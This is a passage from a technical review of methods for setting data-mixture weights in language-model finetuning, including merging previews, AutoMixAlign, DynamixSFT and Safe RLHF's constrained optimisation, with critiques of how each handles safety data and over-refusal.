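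*DomainPilot* (Zhang, 2026) uses one ordinary SFT run instead of separate small runs. Zhang recorded each task's loss while training a 1.7-billion-parameter model, fitted a curve to each task's loss, and gave more data to tasks that seemed slow to learn. After a second run with the new weights, scores on four benchmarks rose by 1.8 to 3.8 points. However, the reasoning behind the new weights is shaky. For four of the five tasks with published constants, the part of the curve that depends on training time is smaller than one ten-billionth, so the estimated learning speed means very little. Zhang did not test safety, although it was one of the eight training tasks.

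### Is low loss the right target for safety?

Validation loss counts every token of a reference answer equally, but the first few tokens often determine whether the model refuses. Suppose the first token of a 50-token refusal determines this alone. Raising its probability from 0.5 to 0.99 makes a refusal nearly certain, but lowers the average loss over the answer by only 0.014.

The predicted weights lowered the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's loss on Tülu 3's safety data by 0.05 per token. Better prediction of stock phrases could account for all of that reduction, without any change in which requests the model refuses. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the predicted weights raised the safety share from 4.7% to 25.3% but did not lower the loss on the safety data. Perplexity on that data was 2.21 with the original weights and 2.23 with the predicted ones.

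The benchmark scores don't answer the question either. Li and colleagues measured safety as the average score on TruthfulQA and ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups. Neither benchmark tests whether a model helps with dangerous requests or refuses borderline ones. Giving a quarter of all tokens to safety data might well increase over-refusal, and these benchmarks would not detect it.

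More safety data doesn't always help, even with blocking harmful requests. *DataRx* (2026) describes three chat models finetuned on school mathematics with different amounts of safety data. The usual trade-off between safety and over-refusal appeared, but when the safety examples came from one dataset, BeaverTails, the models became less safe as its share grew. The paper attributes this to noisy or low-quality examples. Validation loss on held-out BeaverTails examples could easily have fallen at the same time, because those examples would have the same flaws.

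Validation loss is still useful for comparing mixtures on mathematics or code, provided the developer checks the final choice on real tasks. For safety, testing each small run directly on harmful and borderline requests would be better. The developer could set limits on both kinds of failure, discard the weightings that exceed them, and choose the remaining one with the lowest loss on the other tasks. Li and colleagues let a developer multiply a task's loss by an importance factor, but a larger factor for safety would only favor weightings that more closely reproduce the wording of the reference refusals.

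## Can merging separately trained models preview a weighting?

Merging can show roughly which weightings are worth trying without a joint training run for each one, but researchers have hardly tested these previews on safety data. The developer trains one specialist model per task, averages their parameters in many proportions and tests the merged models. The most promising proportions then become the task weights for a few joint training runs.

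### What a preview costs

Let $\theta_t$ be the parameters of the specialist for task t. The preview of a weighting $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_T$ that sums to 1 is the model with parameters

$$\hat\theta_\alpha=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t\theta_t.$$

All the specialists must start from the same model, or their parameters would not correspond to one another. In December 2024, Monzón Maldonado and colleagues called averages of these parameters "fast previews".

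For five tasks and 100 candidate weightings, merging requires 5 training runs and 100 evaluations, while joint training requires 100 of each. The difference in compute is even larger than the difference in training runs, because each specialist trains on only one task's data. The revised version of *Variational Model Merging for Pareto Front Estimation in Multitask Finetuning* (Monzón Maldonado, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training all the specialists takes about as much compute as one joint run. For a 2-billion-parameter translation model, a joint run took 17 hours, each of the two specialists took 8 to 9 hours, and merging took a minute. Trying 21 weightings by joint training would take about 357 hours, compared with less than 19 hours for training the specialists and doing all the merges.

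Merging doesn't reduce the compute needed for evaluation, though. If evaluation takes 29% of the compute in an ordinary search, as in the DPO experiments mentioned earlier, merging can save at most 71%.

### Averaging as an approximation to joint training

Joint training minimises the weighted sum of the task losses, $\sum_t\alpha_t\ell_t(\theta)$. A specialist sits near the minimum of its own task's loss, where the gradient is close to zero, so the loss nearby is approximately

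$$\ell_t(\theta)\approx\ell_t(\theta_t)+\tfrac12(\theta-\theta_t)^\top H_t(\theta-\theta_t).$$

$H_t$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how steeply the loss rises as the parameters move away from the specialist's. The crudest choice is to replace every Hessian with the identity matrix, which assumes that all losses curve equally in all directions. The quantity to minimise is then, apart from a constant,

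$$\sum_t\alpha_t\,\tfrac12\lVert\theta-\theta_t\rVert^2.$$

The gradient of this weighted loss is $\sum_t\alpha_t(\theta-\theta_t)$, which is zero when $\theta=\sum_t\alpha_t\theta_t$. Simple weighted averaging would therefore match joint training exactly if every task's loss were quadratic with the same curvature.

Real losses differ from this in two ways. A small change to one parameter may ruin one task and barely affect another. The approximation also gets worse with distance from the specialist. When one task has nearly all the weight, the merged model stays close to that task's specialist, but balanced weights put it far from all of them. Previews are therefore least reliable for the balanced weightings that developers often want.

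Keeping the Hessians corrects the first problem. The minimum is then

$$\hat\theta_\alpha=\Big(\sum_t\alpha_tH_t\Big)^{-1}\sum_t\alpha_tH_t\theta_t,$$

so a specialist has more influence over the parameters that matter most to its task.

Suppose a model has a single parameter. The safety loss is $4.5(\theta-1)^2$, with a curvature of 9 and its minimum at 1. The code loss is $0.5\theta^2$, with a curvature of 1 and its minimum at 0. If safety has weight α, simple averaging gives θ = α, but joint training gives θ = 9α/(1 + 8α).

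| Safety weight | θ: simple average | θ: joint training | Safety loss: simple average | Safety loss: joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 3.645 | 1.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.125 | 0.045 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.045 | 0.001 |

Simple merging with equal weights gives the model that joint training would produce with a safety weight of 0.1. A developer who liked the merged model at a safety weight of 0.9 and trained with that weight would get a code loss of 0.49 instead of the expected 0.41. Curvature-weighted merging gives the same θ as joint training in every row, but only because both losses are exactly quadratic.

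For a model with a billion parameters, a full Hessian would have a billion billion entries. Monzón Maldonado and colleagues keep only the diagonal, one curvature per parameter, so the formula from the example applies to each parameter separately. They estimate the diagonal either from squared gradients, which takes one extra pass through the data, or with IVON, an optimiser that tracks curvature during training.

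### Using several specialists per task

A single bowl is still a poor description of a loss with several low regions. Monzón Maldonado and colleagues treat exp(−loss) as a probability distribution over parameters, so a quadratic loss corresponds to a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on the specialist. To describe a more complicated shape, they train several specialists per task with different random seeds, or save several checkpoints, and add up the Gaussians around them to form a mixture of Gaussians.

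No direct formula gives the best merged model for such a mixture, so the algorithm starts from a guess. It gives more influence to the Gaussians under which that guess is likely, recomputes the curvature-weighted average, and repeats these two steps 5 to 10 times. Most of the extra time goes into training. The specialists, trained with three seeds for each of the two translation tasks, take about as long as three joint runs.

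The paper argues that more flexible distributions necessarily give estimates of the Pareto front that are at least as good, but its proof doesn't fully establish this. The method fits each distribution to one task's loss, and a better fit to that loss doesn't guarantee a smaller error around the jointly trained model, which is the error that matters.

### Results on images, reviews and translation

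Monzón Maldonado and colleagues tested the three kinds of merging on an 86-million-parameter image classifier (ViT), a 125-million-parameter text classifier (RoBERTa) and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma. The table gives the best score of any merged model, followed in brackets by the best score from joint training with any of the five weightings that the previews ranked highest. Scores are accuracies, except for translation, which is scored in BLEU.

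| Tasks | Simple average | Curvature-weighted | Mixture of Gaussians | Best joint run of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, cars, scenes | 79.2% (84.1%) | 80.0% (84.1%) | 80.5% (83.5%) | 84.4% |
| Traffic signs, aerial images, house numbers | 86.0% (97.1%) | 88.3% (97.2%) | 88.1% (97.2%) | 97.3% |
| Three sets of reviews | 93.5% (95.2%) | 93.6% (95.5%) | 94.1% (95.4%) | 95.5% |
| German and French into English | 25.9 (26.7) | 25.9 (26.7) | 26.2 (26.6) | 26.7 |

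More elaborate merging methods generally produced better merged models, but they did not reliably lead to better weights. Joint training with weights from simple averaging came within 0.3 points of the best run in all four rows, while joint training with weights from the mixture of Gaussians was 0.9 points below the best run in the first row.

These results may reflect the tasks more than the quality of the previews. In the first row, the mixture's top-ranked weighting gave 5% to cars and 80% to scenes, while the best joint run gave 75% to cars and 15% to scenes. In translation, simple averaging's top-ranked weighting gave German 5%, while the best joint run gave it 45%. If such different weightings score almost the same, five chosen at random might have done nearly as well, but Monzón Maldonado and colleagues don't make that comparison.

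None of the experiments used safety data, although the paper cites over-refusal and the loss of safety as reasons to choose weights carefully. Refusals may be harder to preview than classification or translation. In Meta's experiments with Llama 2, a modest increase in safety data turned a helpful answer into a refusal. An average of a cautious specialist and a compliant one might switch from answering to refusing at a quite different weight than a jointly trained model would.

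### Estimating the whole front from a few merges

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MAP*, take a different approach to the Pareto front. They leave the losses alone and fit a formula to the test scores of the merged models. Each specialist's task vector $v_n$ is the difference between its parameters and the starting model's. The merged model is $\theta_0+\sum_n c_nv_n$, where $\theta_0$ is the starting model, and MAP approximates its score on each task by a quadratic function of the coefficients:

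$$\tilde M(c)=e+b^\top c+\tfrac12c^\top Ac.$$

The constants e, b and A are fitted to the scores of a sample of merges, with an extra transformation to keep accuracies between 0 and 1. For N tasks, the function for each score has (N + 1)(N + 2)/2 constants, which is 6 for two tasks and 45 for eight. A standard search algorithm then finds the front of the fitted functions, which takes almost no compute because it needs no further evaluations.

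On image classification with two tasks, MAP evaluated 30 merges and a direct search evaluated 200. Solutions from MAP's front beat those from the direct search in 49.8% of comparisons, so the two methods performed about equally well. With eight tasks, MAP evaluated 250 merges and the direct search evaluated 1,000, and MAP's solutions were better in 65.6% of comparisons. The direct search is a weak baseline in this case because 1,000 merges cover an eight-task space very thinly.

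The coefficients in MAP don't have to sum to 1, so they don't translate directly into task weights. MAP also estimates the Pareto front of merged models, which may lie well below what joint training can achieve.

### Do merges rank weightings correctly?

A preview only needs to rank the weightings correctly, not predict the score of a joint run. The best tests of these rankings come from pretraining and from mid-training, a later stage that uses more carefully chosen data.

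In *MergeMix*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained four specialist models, one each on mathematics, code, instruction data and web text. They then trained real models on 12 mixtures and compared their ranking with the one predicted by merging the specialists. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.92 overall and ranged from 0.72 for language understanding to 0.98 for knowledge. In an earlier test with only mathematics and code, the merged models' scores were consistently offset from those of the real models, but the trends matched.

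The mixture that MergeMix chose averaged 58.4 on the benchmarks. A mixture that the company's data team had tuned by hand averaged 57.9, and size-proportional sampling averaged 54.2. Training the specialists took 20 billion tokens in total, compared with 2 trillion for ten full trial runs.

Wang and colleagues explain the agreement by looking at short training runs. If $g_t$ is task t's gradient at the starting model and s is the learning rate times the number of steps, training a specialist on task t changes its parameters by about $-sg_t$. Averaging the specialists with weights $\alpha_t$ gives a change of about $-s\sum_t\alpha_tg_t$, which is approximately the change from joint training with the same weights. The two changes differ in the next term, which grows with $s^2$, because each joint training step on one task alters the gradients of the others, while a specialist never trains on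 other tasks. Merging therefore misses some of the interference and transfer that develop during training, and this matters more in longer runs.

In *Decouple Searching from Training*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test using 96 reference models of 1.7 billion parameters, each trained on a different mixture. Rankings predicted from merges of seven specialist models had a correlation of 0.81 with the reference models' actual rankings. Small training runs needed more than six times as many tokens to match this. But among the best quarter of the mixtures, the correlation fell to 0.59, and for general language understanding it was zero. Merging was evidently better at ruling out bad mixtures than at choosing between good ones.

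In that experiment, half of each specialist's data was general text. Without the general text, the average correlation fell from 0.79 to 0.65.

### When specialists drift too far apart

Finetuning can produce specialists that merge poorly. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models*, finetuned the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model separately on mathematics and code. As they gave the code specialist more weight in the merge, accuracy on the mathematics test MATH-500 fell from about 85% to below 50%, and no merge matched both specialists.

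They then trained two models on mixtures of the same data, one with 70% mathematics and 30% code and the other with the reverse. Merges of these two models did well on both tasks over a wide range of proportions. A preview based on the pure specialists would therefore have greatly overstated the trade-off from training on mixed data.

A similar failure occurred with response styles. Kim and colleagues merged a specialist that reasons at length with one that answers directly, hoping the user could choose between the two. But the merged model mostly responded like whichever specialist had more weight, regardless of the prompt. This is a worrying sign for safety, which also requires a model to behave in two different ways depending on the request.

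Their remedy is to train in rounds. In each round, they train one model per task on a mixture weighted towards that task, test many merges, use the best merge as the next starting point, and adjust the mixtures according to the scores. Restarting from a single merged model keeps the models from drifting too far apart.

The specialists' training time also affects how well merging works. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, trained Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8 to 4 billion parameters as specialists in mathematics, code, instruction following, multilingual tasks and safety. They saved checkpoints at 0.25 to 5 times the optimal training time, defined as the time that gave the lowest validation loss. Simple averaging got much worse when the specialists overfit, while methods that discard part of each specialist's parameter changes worked best with specialists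 trained well past the optimum. A developer who wants to use simple averages as previews should therefore stop training the specialists before they overfit.

### Can the merged model replace joint training?

If a merged model is good enough, the developer could release it and skip the joint run. Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case for this in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, using safety data in six languages. They finetuned three copies of the 8-billion-parameter Aya 23, one on general data only, one on safety data only, and one on a mixture with 15% safety data. Then they merged the first two and compared the result with the third.

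They tried three methods besides linear averaging. SLERP moves from one model to the other along an arc instead of a straight line. TIES drops each specialist's smallest changes and, where specialists disagree on the direction of a change, keeps the prevailing direction. DARE-TIES removes some changes at random before applying TIES. The table shows how much each model reduced harmful answers relative to Aya 23, and how often GPT-4 preferred its answers to Aya 23's on 200 ordinary prompts.

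| Model | SFT: harm reduction | SFT: win rate | DPO: harm reduction | DPO: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General data only | 41.4% | 70.0% | 39.2% | 70.7% |
| 15% safety data | 56.6% | 67.4% | 54.7% | 71.0% |
| Safety data only | 64.4% | 64.8% | 68.2% | 75.0% |
| Linear merge | 49.1% | 76.0% | 48.6% | 75.0% |
| SLERP merge | 58.2% | 72.6% | 57.8% | 78.0% |
| TIES merge | 45.2% | 74.9% | 65.1% | 63.6% |
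| DARE-TIES merge | 56.1% | 70.0% | 55.9% | 78.5% |

The abstract reports that merging beat mixing by up to 8% in general performance and 10% in safety, but no single model achieved both gains. The 8% gain came from the linear merge after SFT, which reduced harm by 7.5 points less than the mixture did. The 10% gain came from TIES after DPO, which had a win rate 7.4 points lower than the mixture's. SLERP was the only method that improved both scores after both SFT and DPO, and its safety gains were small, at 1.6 and 3.1 points.

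The mixture was also a weak baseline. After DPO, the model trained only on safety data did better than the model trained on the mixture on both measures, so a larger safety share might have closed the gap without any merging. Aakanksha and colleagues tried several blending ratios for the merges but only one mixture of the two datasets. They also did not test borderline requests, so the merged models may have differed from the mixture-trained model in over-refusal.

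In one of their experiments with linear merges, a larger coefficient for the safety model reduced harm and lowered general performance. A developer would expect the same trade-off from a larger safety weight in joint training, but they didn't do a matching series of joint runs to show whether harm and general performance would change at the same rate as in the merges.

Later comparisons have had mixed results. *MAP* compares merging with joint training on image classifiers, averaging scores over 20 sets of preferences between tasks. With two tasks, merging scored 70.7% and joint training 73.6%. With eight tasks, the gap was much wider, with merging at 73.0% and joint training at 89.1%.

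Small language models also seem to do better with joint training. *Multi-task Code LLMs* (2026) compares the two approaches on writing and summarising code. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, joint training scored 1.3% below the specialists on average, linear merging about 7% below, and the worst merging method 28% below. Larger models benefited more from merging, perhaps because they have more room for both sets of changes. *Training-free LLM Merging for Multi-task Learning* (2025) reports that merging beat joint finetuning on question answering by a relative 1.84%.

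In reinforcement learning, *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found no statistically significant difference between the specialists, their merges and a jointly trained model on 168 tasks. With so few tasks, the comparison could easily miss a gap of several points, and the merges did score lower on a finer measure that gave partial credit. The specialists' parameter changes were nearly perpendicular, with cosine similarities of 0.06 to 0.10, which may be why they merged so well.

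## Do weights that adapt during training beat fixed ones?

Adaptive weights have usually beaten the two simplest fixed choices, pooling all the data and sampling every task equally. There is much less evidence that they beat tuned fixed weights. Their main attraction is that the search for good weights takes one or two training runs instead of dozens.

### Excess loss

An adaptive method needs a measure of which tasks the model still has to learn. The loss is a poor measure, because on some tasks it stays high however long the model trains. Suppose the loss on creative writing is 2.0 and can't fall further, while the loss on arithmetic is 0.5 and could fall to 0.1. A rule that puts all the weight on the task with the highest loss would train only on writing and improve neither task.

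AutoMixAlign, the method that Corrado and colleagues developed for DPO, uses excess loss instead. They first train a specialist model on each task and record its loss on every example in its own dataset. While training the joint model, they compare its loss on each example z from task i with the recorded one:

$$E_i(\theta,z)=\max\{L(\theta,z)-L(\theta_i,z),\,0\},$$

where θ stands for the joint model's parameters and $\theta_i$ for the specialist's. If the specialists' losses are 2.0 on writing and 0.1 on arithmetic, a joint model with losses of 2.0 and 0.5 has an excess loss of 0 on writing and 0.4 on arithmetic.

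The max in the formula clips negative values to zero, so an example stops changing the joint model once the model matches the specialist on it. The clipping happens before the averaging, so if the joint model is 0.1 above the specialist on one example and 0.1 below it on another, the average is 0.05 and training on the task continues.

The objective is to minimise the largest average excess loss:

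$$\min_\theta\max_i\frac1{n_i}\sum_{z\in D_i}E_i(\theta,z),$$

where $D_i$ is task i's dataset and $n_i$ its size. In principle, an objective of this kind can reach balanced trade-offs that no fixed weighted sum can.

### One weight update

Corrado and colleagues give two algorithms. The reweighting version keeps an internal weight $q_i$ for each of the k tasks, starting at 1/k, and repeats these steps:

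1. Set the task weights to $\alpha_i=0.9\,q_i+0.1/k$, so that no task's weight falls to zero.
2. Draw examples from all tasks with equal probability.
3. Compute each task's average clipped excess loss, $\bar E_i$.
4. Multiply each $q_i$ by $e^{\bar E_i}$, then rescale the results to sum to 1.
5. Change the model's parameters to reduce $\sum_i\alpha_i\bar E_i$.

The table shows one update with invented losses, assuming that all examples in a task have the same loss and that the weights start equal.

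| Task | Joint model's loss | Specialist's loss | Clipped excess loss | Multiplier | Next task weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.22 | 36.9% |
| Code | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 32.2% |
| Safety | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0 | 1.00 | 30.8% |

The weights move slowly. If the excess losses stayed the same for 20 updates, helpfulness's weight would reach 88% and safety's would fall to 5%. But safety's effective weight is zero from the start, because its examples are clipped and produce no gradient.

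The resampling version uses $\alpha_i$ as the probability of drawing an example from task i and counts every drawn example equally. It also divides $\bar E_i$ by $q_i$ in step 4, which favours tasks with small weights. In the example, the next shares would be 44%, 30% and 26%. As written, this rule stops changing the weights when $\bar E_i/q_i$ is the same for every task, so they should end up roughly proportional to the excess losses rather than concentrated on the worst task.

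Resampling wastes less computation than reweighting when the best weights are very uneven. Corrado and colleagues showed this by combining one safety task of 10,000 examples with ten copies of a 250-example code task. In one epoch, the reweighting version trained on only about 1,136 safety examples, and at most 90% of its responses were non-toxic. The resampling version soon sampled more safety data and reached almost 100%.

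The method takes about as much compute as two DPO runs, regardless of the number of tasks, because the specialists together train on the same amount of data as one joint run. Corrado and colleagues prove that the resampling version converges for convex losses, but neural network losses aren't convex.

### Results on three mixtures

Corrado and colleagues tested both versions on Zephyr, the 7-billion-parameter model from their earlier helpfulness and harmlessness experiment. The table gives the average benchmark score for each mixture. The helpfulness data came from UltraFeedback in the middle column and from Chatbot Arena in the other two.

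| Training | Helpfulness and code | Helpfulness and harmlessness | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.1 | 31.9 | 39.2 |
| Pooled data | 35.1 | 49.4 | 51.0 |
| Equal sampling | 35.5 | 53.2 | 45.0 |
| Average of the specialists | 39.4 | 50.5 | 51.5 |
| AutoMixAlign, reweighting | 41.8 | 53.5 | 54.4 |
| AutoMixAlign, resampling | 40.2 | 53.8 | 53.2 |

Neither equal sampling nor pooled data is a reliable default. Equal sampling beat pooled data by 3.8 points on helpfulness and harmlessness but lost by 6 points on all three tasks. The loss came from code, where accuracy on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, was 49.9% before DPO, 50.0% with pooled data and 27.7% with equal sampling.

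AutoMixAlign's headline gain of 9.42 points is its reweighting version's lead over equal sampling on all three tasks, where equal sampling did unusually badly. The reweighting version led pooled data by 3.4 points and a plain average of the specialists by 2.9. On helpfulness and harmlessness, the better version of AutoMixAlign led equal sampling by only 0.6 points. On helpfulness and code, a merge that gave the helpfulness specialist 75% of the weight scored 40.4, slightly above the resampling version.

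Corrado and colleagues evaluated one model per method, so small leads may be due to chance. They also did not measure over-refusal. Their harmlessness score can't detect it, because it is the share of non-toxic responses on ToxiGen. The helpfulness tests would detect a model that refused ordinary requests, but not one that refused only borderline ones.

ToxiGen is also a weak test of safety training, since DPO on code preferences alone raised the score from 51.6 to 76.3. Among the models trained jointly on all three tasks, the one with the best average had the lowest ToxiGen score (95.9, compared with 99.9 for pooled data), so a developer who put safety first might not choose it.

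### Is it the adaptation that helps?

AutoMixAlign changes the weights and the loss, and Corrado and colleagues tested each change separately on all three tasks. The top row shows the same run in both columns.

| Task weights | Loss | Reweighting | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Ordinary | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| Equal | Clipped | 52.6 | 52.1 |
| Adaptive | Ordinary | 52.6 | 51.4 |
| Fixed at the average from an adaptive run | Clipped | 54.1 | 50.7 |
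| Adaptive | Clipped | 54.4 | 53.2 |

With equal weights, clipping the loss raised the score by at least 7 points. Adapting the weights without clipping helped about as much, and doing both added only another 1 to 2 points. The two versions are almost the same method when the weights are equal, so the difference between their scores with clipping gives a rough idea of the noise. Their averages differ by 0.6 points, and their scores on AlpacaEval, one of the helpfulness tests, differ by 4.2.

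Corrado and colleagues conclude that adaptive weighting is critical. The resampling results support this, since fixing the weights at their average lowered performance by 2.5 points. In the reweighting version, though, fixing them lowered it by only 0.3 points, so the adaptive run was useful mainly for finding good weights, which a developer could then have held constant.

Clipping probably helps by preventing overfitting, much as mSFT does by dropping each dataset at its peak. In a resampling run without clipping, the joint model's loss on the code data fell below the specialist's within the first half epoch. Corrado and colleagues saved checkpoints only every half epoch, so by this measure even the earliest had trained too long on code. If ordinary equal sampling had the same problem, earlier checkpoints might have narrowed the gap.

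### Weighting datasets by how fast the loss falls

Shin, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *DynamixSFT*, adapt the weights in SFT without training any specialists. They treat the choice of dataset as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to work out which slot machine pays best while playing. The payoff is how far a trial training step lowers the loss on a dataset, relative to its current level. The program measures it every 50 steps, rescales the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, and keeps a running average $Q_k$ for each dataset. It then samples dataset k with probability

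$$p_k=(1-\gamma)\frac{p_k^{(0)}e^{\beta Q_k}}{\sum_j p_j^{(0)}e^{\beta Q_j}}+\frac{\gamma}{K},$$

where $p_k^{(0)}$ is the dataset's natural share of the pool and K is the number of datasets. A larger β makes the weights respond more strongly to the payoffs, and γ is the portion that all datasets share equally. Suppose two datasets have natural shares of 90% and 10% and average payoffs of 0.2 and 0.7. With β at 4 and γ at 0.3, the values used for the smaller model, the small dataset's share rises to 47%.

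Shin and colleagues trained two Llama models on the Tülu 2 and Tülu 3 collections, which contain 16 and 19 datasets. The table gives average scores on ten benchmarks.

| Collection and model size | Equal | Proportional to size | Best of three earlier adaptive methods | DynamixSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2, 1B | 24.8 | 26.7 | 27.0 | 27.7 |
| Tülu 2, 8B | 46.7 | 50.0 | 51.0 | 52.6 |
| Tülu 3, 1B | 28.7 | 31.4 | 31.7 | 33.1 |
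| Tülu 3, 8B | 56.7 | 61.6 | 62.2 | 63.1 |

DynamixSFT gained 1.0 to 2.6 points over size-proportional sampling. The scores are averages over three runs with a standard deviation below 0.25, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. But when Shin and colleagues removed the natural shares from the formula, the smaller model's score on Tülu 2 fell from 27.7 to 25.9, which is worse than fixed proportional sampling.

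The comparison also favours the bandit, because Shin and colleagues tried many values of β, γ and the update interval but only two fixed weightings. None of the ten benchmarks tests whether the model refuses harmful requests.

They estimate that the method adds 12.7% to training compute, counting one forward pass (running the model without computing gradients) per dataset every 50 steps. But if the program takes a separate trial step for each dataset, as their description suggests, each dataset also needs a backward pass to compute the gradient and a second forward pass. Under their own assumptions about the compute each pass takes, the overhead would then be about 51%.

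DynamixSFT did less well when another team tested it. In the mSFT experiments, Koh and colleagues averaged 62.1% with DynamixSFT and 61.9% with standard SFT. The whole lead came from the half-billion-parameter model, which scored 36.8% with DynamixSFT and 33.0% with standard SFT. Over the other five models, DynamixSFT averaged about half a point less than standard SFT. Koh and colleagues had tuned the shared training settings for standard SFT, and their datasets were all the same size, so the bandit had no size imbalance to correct.

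### Setting a limit instead of a weight

A developer may find it easier to decide how much harm is acceptable than to decide what share of training should go to safety. With a constraint, the developer sets the limit on harm, and the training program raises the safety weight until the model meets it.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, brought this idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Crowdworkers ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. From these rankings, Dai and colleagues trained a reward model R, which scores helpfulness, and a cost model C, which gives positive scores to harmful answers and negative scores to harmless ones. The training problem is

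$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb E[R]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E[C]+d\le 0,$$

where the averages are over the model's own answers and a larger d makes the limit stricter. To solve it, the program maximises $\mathbb E[R]-\lambda(\mathbb E[C]+d)$. The number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, is the weight on safety relative to helpfulness. The standard way to update it, as *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes, is to move λ in the direction of the violation without letting it fall below zero:

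$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\mathbb E[C]+d)\}.$$

Suppose λ is 1 and the step size η is 0.5. If the model exceeds the limit by 0.4, λ rises to 1.2, and safety's share of the total weight goes from 50% to 55%. If the model is 0.4 inside the limit, λ falls to 0.8 and the share to 44%. In the same framework, a developer could set fixed weights for mathematics and code by hand and put a limit only on harm.

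Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca 7B in three rounds, and harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53% to 2.5%. Human judges also rated the final model as more helpful. These gains can't be credited to the multiplier alone, because each round included new preference data, and the later rounds also included prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful answers.

They tested the multiplier itself by comparing it with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 were better balanced but still did worse than the adaptive multiplier, according to GPT-4. This is stronger evidence for adaptation than a comparison with one or two default weights would be, though they tested nothing between 2 and 5. In well-behaved problems, the best solution under a constraint is also a best solution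 for some fixed weight. An adaptive multiplier would then help mostly by finding that weight, or by taking the model along a better path during training.

A limit on the average cost still allows some answers with a high cost, since nine answers with a cost of −1 offset one with a cost of 9. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF also gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and proposes a version that does.

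Other successors make the method simpler or more flexible. Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025) adapt it to DPO in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*. They first train a model on helpfulness preferences alone, then use it, without a cost model, to train a second model that balances helpfulness against cost. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off while the model generates its answer, without changing the model's parameters.

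Safe RLHF discourages over-refusal only through the helpfulness reward, but a developer can limit over-refusal directly. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) does this in SFT by training for helpfulness under two constraints, one on safety and one on refusals of safe prompts. The constraints apply to individual examples rather than averages. In early experiments with a dataset of about 30,000 examples, the model met the constraints on its training data but not on new prompts, so the researchers switched to a dataset of 330,000.

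*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports how such a multiplier behaved during the training of steering vectors, which are added to the internal activations of an otherwise unchanged model. As refusals of harmful prompts became stronger, refusals of harmless ones also rose above their limit. The multiplier for these false refusals then increased, corrected most of the excess within 150 steps, and then levelled off.

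### The case for tuned fixed weights

Earlier adaptive methods also seemed to beat fixed weights, until other researchers improved the baselines. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, gave every task the same weight and added ordinary protections against overfitting, such as early stopping and a penalty on large parameters. On three image benchmarks and on sets of 10 and 50 robot-control tasks, no specialised multitask optimiser, including PCGrad, consistently did better than this approach.

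The specialised methods were often far slower than training with equal weights. PCGrad took about 35 times as long per epoch on an image benchmark with 40 tasks. On the 50 robot tasks, a run with equal weights took 15 hours, while several of the specialised methods needed more than a week. Kurin and colleagues suggest that these methods help mainly by reducing overfitting, which techniques that use less compute can also do. The large effect of clipping in AutoMixAlign fits that explanation.

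In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, a Google team also tuned the weights. They trained models to translate English into French and Chinese, fixing French's share of the total weight at values from 10% to 90%, and compared them with models trained using five specialised methods. Every method's results fell on the Pareto front formed by the fixed-weight models. In most runs, the methods that adapt their weights barely changed them.

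When the team replaced Chinese with Romanian, which had only 610,000 sentence pairs compared with 41 million for French, a fixed 30–70 split beat all the specialised methods on both languages. Those methods had ended up with nearly equal weights, which led to worse translations of new sentences.

The Google team also found that trying only three widely spaced learning rates caused six to seven times as much variation in the results as changing the random seed, so a new method can appear to win just because one of the three rates happens to suit it. Computing a separate gradient for each task also cut training speed by more than half. When the team used that time to train a larger model with fixed weights, results improved in both languages.

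These translation models were trained from scratch and had 120 million parameters, so the results may not carry over to finetuning. Tests on larger language models have covered only part of the question. Li, Deng and colleagues found that PCGrad did about as well as plain mixing in pretraining, and Koh and colleagues found little benefit from DynamixSFT in supervised finetuning. Dai and colleagues compared the adaptive multiplier with seven fixed weights and got better results with the multiplier. Neither Corrado and colleagues nor Shin and colleagues searched for good fixed weights.

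A fair comparison would give adaptive and fixed weights the same computation. AutoMixAlign takes as much computation as two DPO runs, which is enough for a developer to train one model on pooled data and another with equal sampling, then keep the better one. The better version of AutoMixAlign beats that baseline by 6.3 points on helpfulness and code, 0.6 on helpfulness and harmlessness, and 3.4 on all three. With more computation, the developer could also try weights between these two defaults.

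Each method would also need its own well-tuned learning rate and stopping point, several random seeds, and separate questions for choosing the model and for reporting its score. A method can come out ahead just by landing on a part of the front where the average happens to be higher, so comparing single averages isn't enough. For safety, researchers would have to plot harmful answers against refusals of borderline requests for a range of fixed weights, then check whether the adaptive model does better than that whole curve.

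## How do developers set the weights, and what happens when the balance is wrong?

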